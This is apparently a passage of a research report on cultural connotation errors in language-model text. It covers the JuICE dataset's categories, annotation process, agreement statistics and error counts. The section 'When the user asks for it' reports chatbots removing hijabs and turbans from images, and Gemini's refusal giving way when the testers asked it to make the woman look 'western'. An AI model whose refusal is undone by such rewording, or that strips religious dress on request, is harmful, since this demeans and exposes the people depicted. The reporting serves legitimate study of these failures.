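The two examples differ in whose associations matter. The beards troubled Pakistanis because of what they expected Western viewers to think, while the jasmine troubles Javanese readers because of their own associations, which a Western reader may never have heard of. A person could therefore be good at noticing one kind of connotation and poor at the other. For example, someone who has lived abroad for years may be especially alert to stereotypes about home but less familiar with its ghost stories.

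A misplaced symbol is much easier for an annotator to mark than a pattern across many outputs, because the mistake is in a particular phrase. The complaint about beards was about a whole set of pictures, since there is nothing wrong with a picture of one bearded Pakistani. JuICE's annotators marked spans within a single text. If a model made every Indonesian grandfather in a hundred stories a mystic, each story might be fine, and the annotators would have no span to highlight.

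Text can also state the wrong meaning explicitly, as the sentence in JuICE does, whereas viewers of a picture of jasmine have to interpret it themselves.

### Neighbouring categories

JuICE gives examples of each category. The table shows one for each of the five that are easiest to confuse with a connotation error.

| Category in JuICE | What the text contained | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | An environmental science degree at Universitas Gadjah Mada | The university has no such undergraduate degree |
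| Cultural incoherence | *Capcay*, a saucy stir-fry, as the filling for a pizza cone | The dough would go soggy, but people were supposed to eat it while walking |
| Cultural specificity error | Advice that Indonesia requires modest dress only at religious sites | People expect it in most public places |
| Cultural missingness | A list of Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism or Confucianism | The government recognises both |
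| Implicit linguistic error | The phrase "Nailed It!" for Korean students | The English idiom may not encourage them as a Korean phrase would |

An inaccuracy is a false statement that someone can check. The jasmine sentence is close to one, because "typically" makes it a claim about what people normally think, which a survey could test. If the model had written only that the grandson smelled jasmine and felt at peace, there would be no claim to check, but the scene would still feel wrong to many Javanese readers. A true statement can also mislead, as when a model correctly defined *han*, a Korean idea of collective sorrow, but made it sound specific to funerals.

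Incoherence is the hardest category to separate from connotation, since both can involve two things that don't go together. The pairing is a connotation error when it seems wrong because of what one of the things brings to mind. Korean annotators objected to black garlic in chocolate truffles because Korean desserts don't combine the two, not because black garlic stands for anything, so that error is incoherence. Chrysanthemums on a birthday table in France are a connotation error because the flowers make people think of graves.

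A specificity error gets the boundaries of a custom wrong. For example, a model that had learned about the association between jasmine and ghosts could easily write that all Indonesians fear the smell. Missingness means that the text leaves out something important. Implicit linguistic errors concern tone and phrasing. Javanese, for instance, has polite and familiar styles of speech, and a grandson who used the familiar style with his grandfather would sound rude whatever he said.

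These boundaries are blurry, even in JuICE's own examples. JuICE lists a bus driver "commanding buses with a shout" as an inaccuracy, although no reference book records how other drivers would respond. Two people who sorted the same errors into the categories agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### A way to tell the categories apart

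JuICE defines its categories but doesn't specify an order for considering them. The questions below, which are not from JuICE, are a rough aid for applying its definitions to an objection that a native reader has already explained. The first question answered "yes" decides the category.

1. Does the text attribute a custom to more people, places or occasions than really have it, or to fewer? If so, it is a specificity error.
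2. Does it state something that a reference book or official record contradicts? If so, it is an inaccuracy.
3. Would the objection disappear if a native speaker expressed the same thought more naturally? If so, it is an implicit linguistic error.
4. Does the objection depend on a symbol, a feeling or a judgement about people that the words bring to mind? If so, it is a connotation error.
5. Could the writer fix the text by adding something, without changing what is there? If so, it is missingness.
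6. If none of these applies, do the parts of the scene simply not belong together? If so, it is incoherence.

A Korean text about a school activity says, under the heading "inclusion", that students in wheelchairs can "pass", meaning skip it, or use a separate scoring system. JuICE calls this an implicit linguistic error, partly because the word for "pass" is informal Korean borrowed from English. But a more formal word would still tell disabled students to sit out, and JuICE's explanation says that the standard terms for this are negative too. It recommends giving the students a role such as referee or coach. So the answer to question 3 is no, and under question 4 this is a connotation error, because the text implies that these students don't really belong in the activity. There are two objections to the span, one to the informal word and one to the message, and a single label can record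 only one of them.

In another text, a character in a Seoul sports bar grips a soda during a big football match. JuICE classifies this as missingness because people usually have fried chicken and beer at such matches. According to the explanation, a person could drink soda there, and it only feels slightly out of place. There is no mention of soda suggesting anything, such as childishness or illness, so the answer to question 4 is no. Adding a beer to the next table would leave the soda in the character's hand, so the answer to question 5 is also no, and the example is classified as incoherence. It would be a connotation error if Korean readers said that the soda made the character look like a child.

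The last case is an Indonesian text that mentions "*kegiatan keagamaan/pengajian*". The first phrase means religious activities in general, and *pengajian* is Islamic study or recitation. The slash equates the two, which implies that the students are Muslim. Under Question 1 this is a specificity error, and JuICE also labels it that way. A Christian or Hindu Indonesian might well feel left out, but that feeling would result from the mistake about scope, so correcting the scope would remove it.

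### Characters, irony and readers who disagree

Suppose a grandmother in a Javanese story loves the smell of jasmine at night because her late husband grew it under their window. Her feeling is unusual but believable, so it isn't an error. The JuICE sentence is different because it presents peace as the usual association, with no sign that this is one character's opinion.

The tutor sentence also leaves unclear who thought the man an unlikely tutor. If some parents in the story had assumed he was the caretaker when they saw him, the prejudice would be theirs, and the story could later prove them wrong. Novelists sometimes leave a point of view unclear on purpose, and readers who know an author's other books may trust her to have a reason. Machine-written text has no such author, so readers have to rely on the story and the request. JuICE's word "unintended" makes most sense if it refers to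 the intentions of the user, who presumably wanted a story about a tutor and not a slur.

A mismatched connotation is not an error if the writer intends it as irony. A horror story might begin with a tourist in a Javanese guesthouse who smells jasmine at midnight and thinks how peaceful it is. Javanese readers would recognise the scent as a sign of a spirit, though he does not, and the irony depends on that association. Like the boy in Ryle's example who practises a parody of a wink, the writer is deliberately doing something that could be taken for clumsiness. An annotator has to read further to tell irony from error. If the rest of the story makes use of the reader's unease, the sentence is irony, but if the story carries on as though nothing were wrong, it is probably a mistake.

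Readers can recognise a connotation without sharing the belief behind it. A Javanese engineer who thinks ghosts are nonsense still knows that a sudden smell of jasmine in a story suggests a ghost, just as many people who aren't superstitious know why a hotel has no thirteenth floor. A reader's disbelief therefore isn't evidence that a model got the connotation right.

One reader's unfamiliarity with the association proves little. A person of Javanese descent who grew up in the Netherlands might never have heard of it, and familiarity can also vary within a country. At the Pakistani workshop, one participant described ten days of celebrations for Nauroz, the spring new year, with contests in which people try to break each other's eggs. Another described music and sports, and a third had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. The festival clearly means something to some Pakistanis, so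 anyone describing its meaning has to specify which ones. JuICE's annotators had all spent at least half their lives in the country whose texts they judged, so the collection may miss meanings that survive mainly among emigrants.

Meanings also change. An Indian participant told Qadri and colleagues that covering the head used to be part of Punjabi culture. The participant's mother and grandmother had done it, but no woman in the villages still did. A Pakistani participant said one picture looked like Pakistan in the 1970s. By these accounts, a headscarf that looks dated in a Punjabi village today would be right in a story set there fifty years ago. While a meaning is still changing, older and younger readers can each be right about their own generation, and a writer can reasonably follow either. Presenting one generation's meaning as everybody's would be an error. JuICE's researchers expect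 some of their annotations to go out of date as meanings change.

### When the user asks for it

Users sometimes request the offensive treatment themselves. In October 2026 the *Guardian* asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman (Young, 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*). ChatGPT and Grok complied. Claude replied that it had no image-editing feature and would not remove someone's hijab anyway. Gemini at first refused, saying that it could not alter a person's appearance without consent, but it produced a picture of the woman without the hijab when the testers asked it to make her look more "western". ChatGPT and Gemini also removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit, although Gemini again refused to remove the turban until the testers used the word "western". The Saudi newspaper Arab News ran its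 own tests, in which ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all removed a hijab (*AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women's images, Guardian finds*, 2026).

The *Guardian* ran its tests after Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted a picture of a real Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Nobody has established which software was used. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) points out that the women in the test pictures were not real, so the results don't prove that every chatbot would do the same to a photograph of a real person.

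If a user asks a chatbot to uncover a Muslim woman's hair in a picture, it would be odd to call the result a connotation error, because the user got what they asked for. Someone who does this to humiliate her usually understands what the hijab means and chooses it for that reason. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, against the companies behind Grok and X. She alleges that Grok posted sexualised images of her at other users' request, and argues that the removal of her hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity". Her allegations are unproven. If they are true, the main wrongs are abuse and a lack of consent. Better knowledge of symbolism would not have stopped the people who typed the requests, though it might have helped the chatbot refuse them.

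The chatbots' explanations are better examples of connotation errors. ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress in another AI-generated picture. When the testers asked about the difference, Grok called removing the hijab a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". This treats a religious garment as a matter of styling, much as a sacred object is treated as a trivial commodity in JuICE's definition. ChatGPT said that removing a dress would expose the woman's body, while removing a hijab only changes a head covering. That distinction assumes that hair is not private, but many women wear a hijab to keep their hair private. ChatGPT later accepted that exposing it could be "a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice". A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour may not reveal what caused the behaviour, but it can contain connotation errors like any other text.

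Gemini also appears to have made a connotation error when it responded to the word "western" by removing the woman's hijab. The new request didn't mention the hijab, and millions of women in Europe and North America wear one. Taking it off to make a woman look western implies that a woman who covers her hair doesn't belong in the West. However, if the earlier request was still part of the conversation, Gemini may instead have inferred the testers' intent from it.

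In other cases, the user's wishes can't excuse the result because nobody asked for it. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* describes tests in which image tools automatically removed women's hijabs, with no option to keep them.

Taking the hijab off a woman who wears one is offensive, but a picture of a Muslim woman with uncovered hair is not in itself an error. A participant from Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, told Qadri and colleagues that she didn't want pictures of Kashmiri women to show only women in hijabs. She also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim.

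### Whether "error" is the right word

Qadri and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to represent a culture, although the word "error" implies that there is. Participants in their Pakistani workshop disagreed about what they wanted. One person defended pictures of women in traditional clothes as typical of the culture. Another replied that at least one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society". A third said that officials and ambassadors would want pictures of a cleaned-up Pakistan, while the group wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in.

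Some disagreements in the workshops came from gaps in knowledge, and people resolved them by telling each other about their customs. In the argument about clothes, however, everyone knew what Pakistani women wear but disagreed about what a picture of Pakistan should show. An annotator who marks the traditional clothes as an error takes one side of that argument, and the dataset then records that judgement as if it were a measurement. JuICE acknowledges that cultural judgements are plural and subjective, and warns users not to treat the annotations as an absolute truth about a culture.

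One reply, in line with Hall's idea of preferred readings, is to narrow the claim to a group, a time and a setting. The claim that many Javanese readers today would find a sudden smell of jasmine in a family's pavilion eerie is harder to dispute than "Jasmine means death in Indonesia." A researcher could test the narrower claim by asking such readers, and if older and younger readers differ, could add that to the claim.

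Even the narrow claim only describes how people would react. To call the sentence an error, we also need some idea of what the writing was for. If a user asked for a calm family scene in Java and the people who know such homes best find it eerie, the story hasn't done what the user asked. A gift idea fails in the same way if it would upset the recipient. We can judge both by the user's purpose without deciding what Javanese culture really is.

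The reply works less well for unintended baggage. Some readers would certainly take the tutor sentence as a slight against Black men and factory workers. Others might see it as an honest account of how people judge strangers, and the user's request may not favour either reading. Asking more readers would show how common each reaction is, but not how much offence a writer should be willing to risk. Annotators who mark the sentence as an error are therefore partly judging how people ought to write about race and class, and other readers can disagree without being mistaken about any custom.

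## How annotators find and confirm an error

Readers from the same country can disagree about what a text suggests, so anyone collecting errors needs a rule for which objections to keep. *JuICE* keeps an error only if two people who know the country accept it. Language models do much of the remaining work, including most of the sorting into categories. Both the rule and the sorting affect which connotation errors end up in the collection.

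### Producing the texts

The researchers wrote 20 prompts for stories and 20 for creative ideas, and used the same ones for every country. They took the topics (food, holidays, sports, family, education and work) from BLEnD, an earlier set of questions about everyday life. For how-to advice, they chose prompts about particular customs from CultureBank, a collection of cultural norms gathered from online communities. They used ten prompts each for the United States, South Korea and Indonesia, but CultureBank had only five for Bangladesh, so each model answered those twice.

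Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B) answered every prompt in at most 400 words. They answered in both English and the country's main language for South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and only in English for the United States. Each of the seven combinations of country and language has 150 responses, for a total of 1,050. Gemini translated the prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. The jasmine sentence appears in English in JuICE, so it presumably comes from the English responses about Indonesia.

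The researchers had another model, gpt-oss-120b, correct the responses' grammar, spelling and punctuation first, so that typing mistakes wouldn't distract the annotators. It was instructed to leave everything else alone as far as possible. The jasmine sentence is grammatical, so these instructions gave no reason to change it. After this step, annotators were reading lightly edited texts, not exactly what a user would have seen, and they still found many plain language mistakes, especially in Bengali.

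### Marking and checking

The researchers recruited 44 native speakers, 14 for Bangladesh and 10 for each of the other countries. Most came through universities or Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. All had to know English well.

Two of these people read each response separately. They highlighted any words that struck them as wrong, marked each error as cultural or linguistic, explained the problem in their own words and rated its criticality (how serious it was) as high, medium or low. Two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, went through the same responses and listed suspected error spans with reasons. The researchers wanted to catch errors that people had overlooked and to compare what people and models flagged.

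Next, the annotators checked the errors. If one of a response's two readers had found an error, the other decided whether to keep it. If a model had found it, both readers decided. They could also correct the error's explanation or its classification as cultural or linguistic. An error stayed in the collection only if everyone who checked it agreed. A person who marks an error presumably believes it is one, so two people support every error in the collection.

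JuICE doesn't report who first marked the jasmine sentence, so the details here are invented. An annotator called Sari highlights the nine words, chooses "cultural", writes that a sudden smell of jasmine means a spirit is near, and rates the error as medium. The other reader, Budi, didn't mark the sentence when he read the story, but when he sees Sari's note he remembers his grandmother saying the same thing and accepts it. If he had associated jasmine only with weddings and rejected the note, the error would have been discarded. If Gemini had found the error instead, both Sari and Budi would have had to accept it for it to be kept.

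### Rewriting, merging and sorting

Some annotators marked only fragments of a phrase, and some wrote their explanations in languages other than English. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote every explanation in clear English, keeping local words where they helped, and adjusted each highlight to match an exact stretch of the response. It was instructed to give priority to any comment from the person who had checked the error, and not to add information. The researchers compared 200 rewritten notes with the originals and found added details in two and no new factual mistakes.

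That rate is low, but it matters when reading the explanations closely. The published note on the jasmine sentence mentions the *pendopo* and funeral customs as well as spirits, while Sari's imaginary note mentioned only a spirit. The published wording alone doesn't show whether each point came from the person who objected, a second reader or a model.

The same model then compared errors whose spans overlapped and merged those that concerned the same problem. If Sari marked the whole phrase and GPT-5.1 marked only "harbinger of peace", and both explanations mentioned ghosts, the model merged the two errors. If GPT-5.1's explanation was instead that "harbinger" was too literary for the story, the errors stayed separate. The researchers checked 50 of these comparisons and found no mistakes.

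Annotators never chose the label "cultural connotation error". The researchers deliberately left the finer categories out of the task so that people would react naturally and explain themselves freely. The researchers later sorted some of the errors by hand. They then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro definitions of all eight categories, with two examples of each, and the model assigned each remaining error to one category based on the request, the response, the span and the explanation.

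The researchers labeled the jasmine sentence a connotation error, then gave it to the model as one of two examples of the category. The other was the sentence about the Black tutor. The model has to infer what a connotation error is from a two-part definition and these two examples, which have little in common.

The label also depends on how the annotator worded the objection. The model could reasonably have labelled Sari's objection a cultural inaccuracy if she had written "Jasmine is for funerals, not relaxation", and it might have chosen incoherence if she had written that a peaceful mood didn't suit an old pavilion after dark. Any count of connotation errors in JuICE therefore counts the explanations that a model classified that way.

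### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To see how reliable the sorting was, the researchers compared the model's choices with a person's, and one person's with another's. The simplest measure would be the percentage of errors on which two sorters agree. This can look impressive when one category is much more common than the rest, because two people who nearly always choose the common category will agree most of the time even if they're guessing. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that allows for this, which is now called Cohen's kappa:

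κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the two sorters agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random.

Suppose that two people sort 100 errors into "connotation" and "other", with these invented results:

| Invented counts | Second person: connotation | Second person: other | Total |
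|---|---|---|---|
| First person: connotation | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First person: other | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 6 + 84 = 90 errors, so pₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would choose "connotation" in 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 of cases and "other" in 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, so pₑ is 0.804. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. This is much lower than 90 per cent, but it is a fairer measure of agreement on connotation, because at least one annotator chose that label for 16 errors and both chose it for only six.

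On a sample of 191 errors from JuICE, the kappa was 0.56 between the model and a person and 0.59 between two people, which the researchers call moderate agreement. The model matched a person's choices almost as well as another person did, so having people sort all the errors would probably not have made the labels much more consistent. But the two people didn't agree very well either. If chance agreement were 20 per cent, for example, a kappa of 0.59 would mean that they chose the same category for about 67 per cent of errors.

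Both figures cover all eight categories together, and the researchers give no separate figure for connotation. Agreement on connotation alone may well be lower, because sorters probably find a spelling mistake easier to classify than an unwelcome association. Kappa here also measures only agreement on how to sort errors that others have already accepted. The best evidence on whether people agree that something is an error at all comes from the checking stage.

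### Why people accepted more errors from models

People accepted between 64 and 87 per cent of the errors another person had found, depending on the country and language. They accepted between 84 and 93 per cent of the errors a model had found.

| Responses | Errors found by the other person | Errors found by Gemini 3 Pro | Errors found by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 64% | 84% | 86% |
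| South Korea, Korean | 79% | 91% | 92% |
| South Korea, English | 82% | 91% | 91% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 72% | 88% | 88% |
| Indonesia, English | 76% | 89% | 90% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| Bangladesh, English | 73% | 88% | 87% |

One possible reason for the gap is that the models tended to report more obvious errors. This seems more likely than that they understood these cultures better than people who grew up in them. Thick errors made up 46.5 per cent of the errors that people found, 39.1 per cent of Gemini's and 24.0 per cent of GPT's. A second reader can confirm a misspelling at a glance, but has to think about whether a scent is eerie. The differences between countries partly fit this explanation. People accepted the errors that others reported most often in the Bengali responses, where language mistakes were most common, and least often in the American ones,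 where about seven in ten of the errors that people found were thick.

Obviousness can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemini found proportionally far more thick errors than GPT did, yet people accepted the errors the two models found at almost the same rate.

Annotators may also have marked more minor errors. In the American responses, they rated about half of the errors they marked as low in criticality, compared with about a sixth in the Bengali ones. The settings where annotators marked more minor errors were generally also those where they rejected more of each other's annotations, perhaps because one annotator might mark a slightly off phrase to be thorough and the next might not think it matters. The English responses about Bangladesh are an exception, with few minor errors and many rejections.

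The models may also have been more persuasive. A model produces a fluent, confident reason for everything it marks, while a tired annotator may write "sounds weird". In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) showed in an experiment with 410 annotators that a model's suggestions can strongly influence people on subjective tasks. The annotators labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as the reasons New Yorkers gave for getting vaccinated. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a model.

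Without suggestions, the labels chosen by at least three of five people overlapped by 40 per cent with GPT-4's. With suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81 and 87 per cent. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance, the overlap with labels that all five people chose rose from 8 to 38 per cent. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from four excerpts to 19, which would have changed an analyst's account of what mattered to the community. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but didn't work faster.

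This makes persuasion plausible in JuICE, but it remains conjecture. JuICE's readers knew the country and had already gone through the response on their own, whereas Schroeder's annotators saw the suggestions before deciding, and most had no special connection to the communities in the excerpts. An explanation can also change someone's mind for a good reason. Budi accepted the jasmine error because Sari's note reminded him of something he knew, and a note from GPT-5.1 could also have reminded him.

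A simple test would be to mix in some made-up errors with fluent explanations, such as the claim that Indonesians consider the smell of coffee unlucky, and count how many people accept them. Another would be to show the same genuine error to two groups of readers, one with the annotator's rough note and the other with a model's polished version. Without such a test, the higher acceptance rates show that people were willing to agree with the models, but the quality of the errors may explain only part of that willingness.

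### Whose reading the collection records

Eight of the ten Korean annotators, ten of the 14 Bangladeshis and six of the ten Indonesians were under 25. Only the American group included anyone aged 45 or older. Nine of the Korean annotators were women, and 13 of the Bangladeshis were men. The JuICE researchers acknowledge that the collection may favour errors that younger and better-educated people notice.

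With groups this small, one person can be the only representative of half the population. If the Bangladeshi annotators shared the work equally, the one woman read about a seventh of the responses about her country, and two men judged each of the rest. The prompts cover family, food and holidays, and women in Bangladesh may notice things in a story about a new bride or a mother-in-law's kitchen that a male student doesn't. In Korea, a group of students in their early twenties may have little experience arranging a funeral or choosing a present for a business partner. These are guesses about what is missing, since nobody has had older Koreans or Bangladeshi women review the same texts.

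Young annotators can mark errors that older readers would not, as well as miss errors that older readers would catch. For example, two young annotators in China might both mark the plain smiling emoji as an error, although older people send it to be friendly. Their generation's reading would then enter the record as the whole country's.

For the jasmine sentence, the most relevant fact about the annotators is whether they were Javanese, but the published table lists only their gender and age. Universitas Gadjah Mada, one of the institutions behind the collection, is in Yogyakarta, a centre of Javanese culture. If much of the recruiting happened there, the Indonesian group probably had a higher share of Javanese people than the country as a whole. That would have made this error easier to catch, and errors about associations from Papua or North Sumatra harder to catch.

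The make-up of the annotator group also affects which models score well. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for human annotators. The paper simulates disagreement between a larger and a smaller group of annotators, each with its own correct answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated, although it was always right by its own group's standards. Similarly, a model that reads Korean stories as a 60-year-old does might do badly when researchers compare its judgements with those of students.

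### What the two-person rule removes

Each response had only two human readers, so a majority vote was impossible. The researchers kept an error only if both readers agreed on it, rather than keeping everything that either one objected to. They describe the result as a conservative set of errors. This rule removes slips, misreadings and personal dislikes, and anyone who uses the collection knows that two people agreed on each error.

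Requiring two readers to agree also removes meanings that only part of a country shares. Suppose only Javanese people, about 40 per cent of Indonesians, associate a sudden smell of jasmine with spirits, and the researchers choose two Indonesian readers at random. The probability that both know the association is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. There is a 48 per cent chance that only one knows it, and the other can then overrule them. If 95 per cent of Indonesians know something, such as the date of independence, the probability that both readers know it is about 90 per cent. These figures are rough, because a reader who doesn't know about jasmine may still accept a good explanation, and Indonesians of other backgrounds may have picked up the association from Javanese friends.

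This probably affects connotation errors more than factual ones. A reader who doubts that Universitas Gadjah Mada lacks a degree in environmental science can check the university's website, but one who doubts that jasmine is eerie can mostly only consult their own memory or ask around. A second reader may also reject a vague note about a phrase that would have bothered them if someone had explained it better. The low acceptance rate in the American responses, where thick errors were most common, is weak evidence for this difference because the researchers don't report which kinds of error people rejected.

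Requiring complete agreement can exclude much of the material when annotators come from different countries. In an earlier study, *Exploring cross-cultural differences in English hate speech annotations*, people in five countries labelled posts as hateful or not, and all five countries agreed on only 56.2 per cent of them. The disagreements came mostly from the annotators' own views on divisive topics and from different interpretations of sarcasm, which, like connotation, depends on what readers take the words to imply.

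If a sentence has no marked error, the annotators may have found it fine, or one may have objected and been overruled by a single other person. Users of the collection can't tell which happened. When a model flags a sentence to which only one annotator objected, the scoring counts the flag as a mistake.

### Reading alone and reading together

The people who marked errors for JuICE never discussed them. Someone who checked an error could write a comment, but the person who had found it couldn't reply. In the South Asian workshops, Qadri and colleagues had people judge pictures alone and then discuss them as a group. A Sri Lankan participant thought that five people would each point out something different in the same picture, and that the discussion would give them all "a more keen eye" the next time.

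Conversation could have helped with jasmine. Budi might have asked whether brides wear it too, and Sari might have answered that they do, but that nobody is getting married in this story and nothing in it explains the smell. Together they would have reached a narrower and more accurate claim than either would have written alone. Two people who still disagreed would at least know what they disagreed about. In the workshops, talking helped resolve some disagreements, though not all, even about what a picture should show.

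In a group, a confident speaker can win over people whose first reaction was different and equally sound, and their agreement then looks like independent confirmation. Having everyone write down their own view before the discussion, as the workshops did, preserves those first reactions. Time is a greater obstacle, because a workshop takes about four hours and nobody could get through 1,050 responses at that rate.

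In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) first developed categories of error from three small focus groups and 15 individual surveys. They considered this analysis interpretive, so they settled disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate agreement. Then 108 annotators read stories set in places they knew, chose a category for each error and added comments. The annotations therefore record how the reader classified each error, which JuICE doesn't do. But each story had only one reader, so nobody else confirmed the errors.

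A cheaper option is to have models simulate the discussion. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports a test of this on 336 remarks that two experts had first labelled differently and then discussed until they agreed. The simulated experts started from the real experts' original labels and debated each case, but they reached the real experts' final verdict only about half the time. Giving the models descriptions of the experts to imitate didn't make them more accurate. There is little reason to expect better results for connotation, where a person may bring up something that no model would think of.

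### Keeping disagreement as data

Researchers can record each annotator's judgment instead of making annotators agree. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) asked native Arabic speakers from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria to rate the cultural appropriateness of 9,738 model responses from 1 to 5. Three people, usually from different regions, rated each response and had to justify every rating in writing. Overall agreement was 0.54 on a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5.

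The researchers then looked at the 50 responses with the widest spread of ratings. Each had received both a 1 and a 5, and in almost every case the raters at both extremes had written a coherent reason. One response was a story about an educated woman who divides her inheritance equally with her infant brother, although Islamic law ordinarily gives a son twice as much as a daughter. Two raters gave the story a 1 and the third gave it a 5. The researchers attribute the split to whether readers judged the story as fiction or by what it seemed to endorse.

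If only two of those three people had read the story, one of the three possible pairs would have agreed to reject it and the other two pairs would have been divided. Under a rule requiring both readers to agree, the objection would therefore have had a one in three chance of being upheld. The average rating, 2.3, is also a poor summary because it doesn't reflect any of the readers' views. Altinisik and colleagues use averages to score the models, but they warn that an average can hide a minority's view.

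The written reasons also exposed some mistakes. For a question about the right age for a daughter to move in with her boyfriend, one annotator's rating didn't match their explanation, and the researchers classed it as an annotator error. Without the explanation, the rating would have looked like a difference of opinion.

People may also disagree because the instructions are unclear. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators therefore first tried out the guidelines on about 50 samples, and the researchers revised them before five people labelled each item independently. All five chose different labels in only about 1 per cent of cases, which the researchers take as a sign that the guidelines were clear. This is fairly weak evidence, because if there were five labels, people choosing at random would all differ only about 4 per cent of the time. The trial run is still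 a sensible precaution, because an annotator who hasn't been told whether a character's own prejudice counts as an error will have to guess.

Texts can be ambiguous too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree with people mostly about the texts on which people disagree with one another, and that different models also disagree more about those texts. It concludes that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. When a connotation is ambiguous, this may be noticeable only to someone who compares several readers. For example, a Javanese reader may be certain that the jasmine means a ghost, while a reader from Papua may be just as certain that it's only a nice smell.

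Not every disagreement between annotators reflects a meaningful difference between cultures. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) had four people of different generations, from the United States, the European Union and Eastern Europe, score models' answers, and it treats the variation in their scores as equally valid perspectives. With so few people, a difference between two regions could just as easily be a difference between two individuals. Finding out whether jasmine's connotations for Indonesians vary by ethnic group or by age would take several readers from each group.

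How much disagreement to keep also depends on the purpose. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) points out that a model may have to imitate an expert, a particular group of annotators or a whole range of views, which are different targets. A publisher checking a story meant for Javanese families needs to know how Javanese readers take it. A chatbot that writes for all of Indonesia would do better with the full range of views, so that it can avoid mentioning a scent that delights some readers and frightens others.

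### What a good record contains

A useful record would let a later reader reconstruct the disagreement and judge it for themselves. The entries below are invented, except for the span and its category.

| What to record | Example: the jasmine sentence |
|---|---|
| The text and its purpose | The whole story, the user's request, the model, the country and the language |
| The span | "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace" |
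| Who found it | A person, before seeing any model's suggestions |
| The original explanation | Sari's note in her own words, next to the edited English version |
| The claimed meaning and its limits | A sudden, unexplained smell suggests a spirit, mainly to Javanese readers; bridal jasmine doesn't |
| Every verdict, with reasons | Budi accepts it; a third reader, from Papua, finds the sentence pleasant |
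| How serious it is | Medium, because the scene is supposed to be calming |
| The category and who chose it | Connotation, chosen by the researchers; second choice, inaccuracy |
| Relevant background | Each reader's age group, home region and, if they agree to share it, ethnicity or religion |
| The date | May 2026 |

The record needs a separate field for the limits of the meaning, because otherwise someone may treat the record as a rule against jasmine. Recording a second choice of category takes the sorter only a moment and would show which errors fall between two categories. Keeping rejected errors, with the reasons for rejecting them, would let researchers test whether the two-person rule removes more connotation errors than factual ones.

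In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) scored models on their knowledge of Saudi dialect and noted whether each point on their checklist had a clear right answer or called for judgement. They justified each score by referring to particular words in the response. They identify "ambiguous framing", which covers text that misleads or strikes the wrong tone without being false, as the category that depends most on the evaluator and most needs a check on whether evaluators agree. If a collection of cultural errors also labelled entries as clear-cut or a matter of judgement, users would know which ones they could verify in a reference book and which ones they would need to ask more readers about.

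Background details have to stay fairly general when the group of annotators is small. Anyone who knows the Bangladeshi annotators could identify the only woman among them from her gender alone, and she may have written frankly about religion or her own family. Reporting only broad age groups and regions reduces the risk, but recruiting more women would protect her privacy better and give the collection more than one woman's perspective on Bangladesh.

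## How common the errors are, by kind of text

The main studies count connotation errors together with other mistakes in language models' stories, advice, translations and short answers, so none gives a separate rate for connotation errors. Each count depends on the texts, the readers and what the researchers asked the readers to look for.

### Thick and thin errors in JuICE

*JuICE* contains 7,470 errors in 1,050 responses, about seven per response, or one for every four or five sentences. Thick errors make up 40.5 per cent of the total, roughly 3,000. They make up 46.5 per cent of the errors that people found. This share is higher because the two models that also searched the texts flagged proportionally more thin errors.

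Five of the eight categories count as thick: connotation errors, incoherence, specificity errors, missingness and implicit linguistic errors. Together they make up 40.5 per cent of all errors, so connotation errors can't exceed that share. The researchers charted every category by country and by who found the errors, but the text of their paper gives no percentage for connotation errors. If the five categories were equally common, connotation errors would make up about 8 per cent of the total, or some 600, but there is no reason to expect that.

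The table shows how the errors are distributed. Each row covers 150 responses, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Responses | Errors | Thick share | Thick errors per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 661 | 50.2% | 2.2 |
| South Korea, Korean | 1,107 | 41.7% | 3.1 |
| South Korea, English | 1,009 | 40.2% | 2.7 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 1,237 | 38.3% | 3.2 |
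| Indonesia, English | 907 | 45.1% | 2.7 |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 1,734 | 35.6% | 4.1 |
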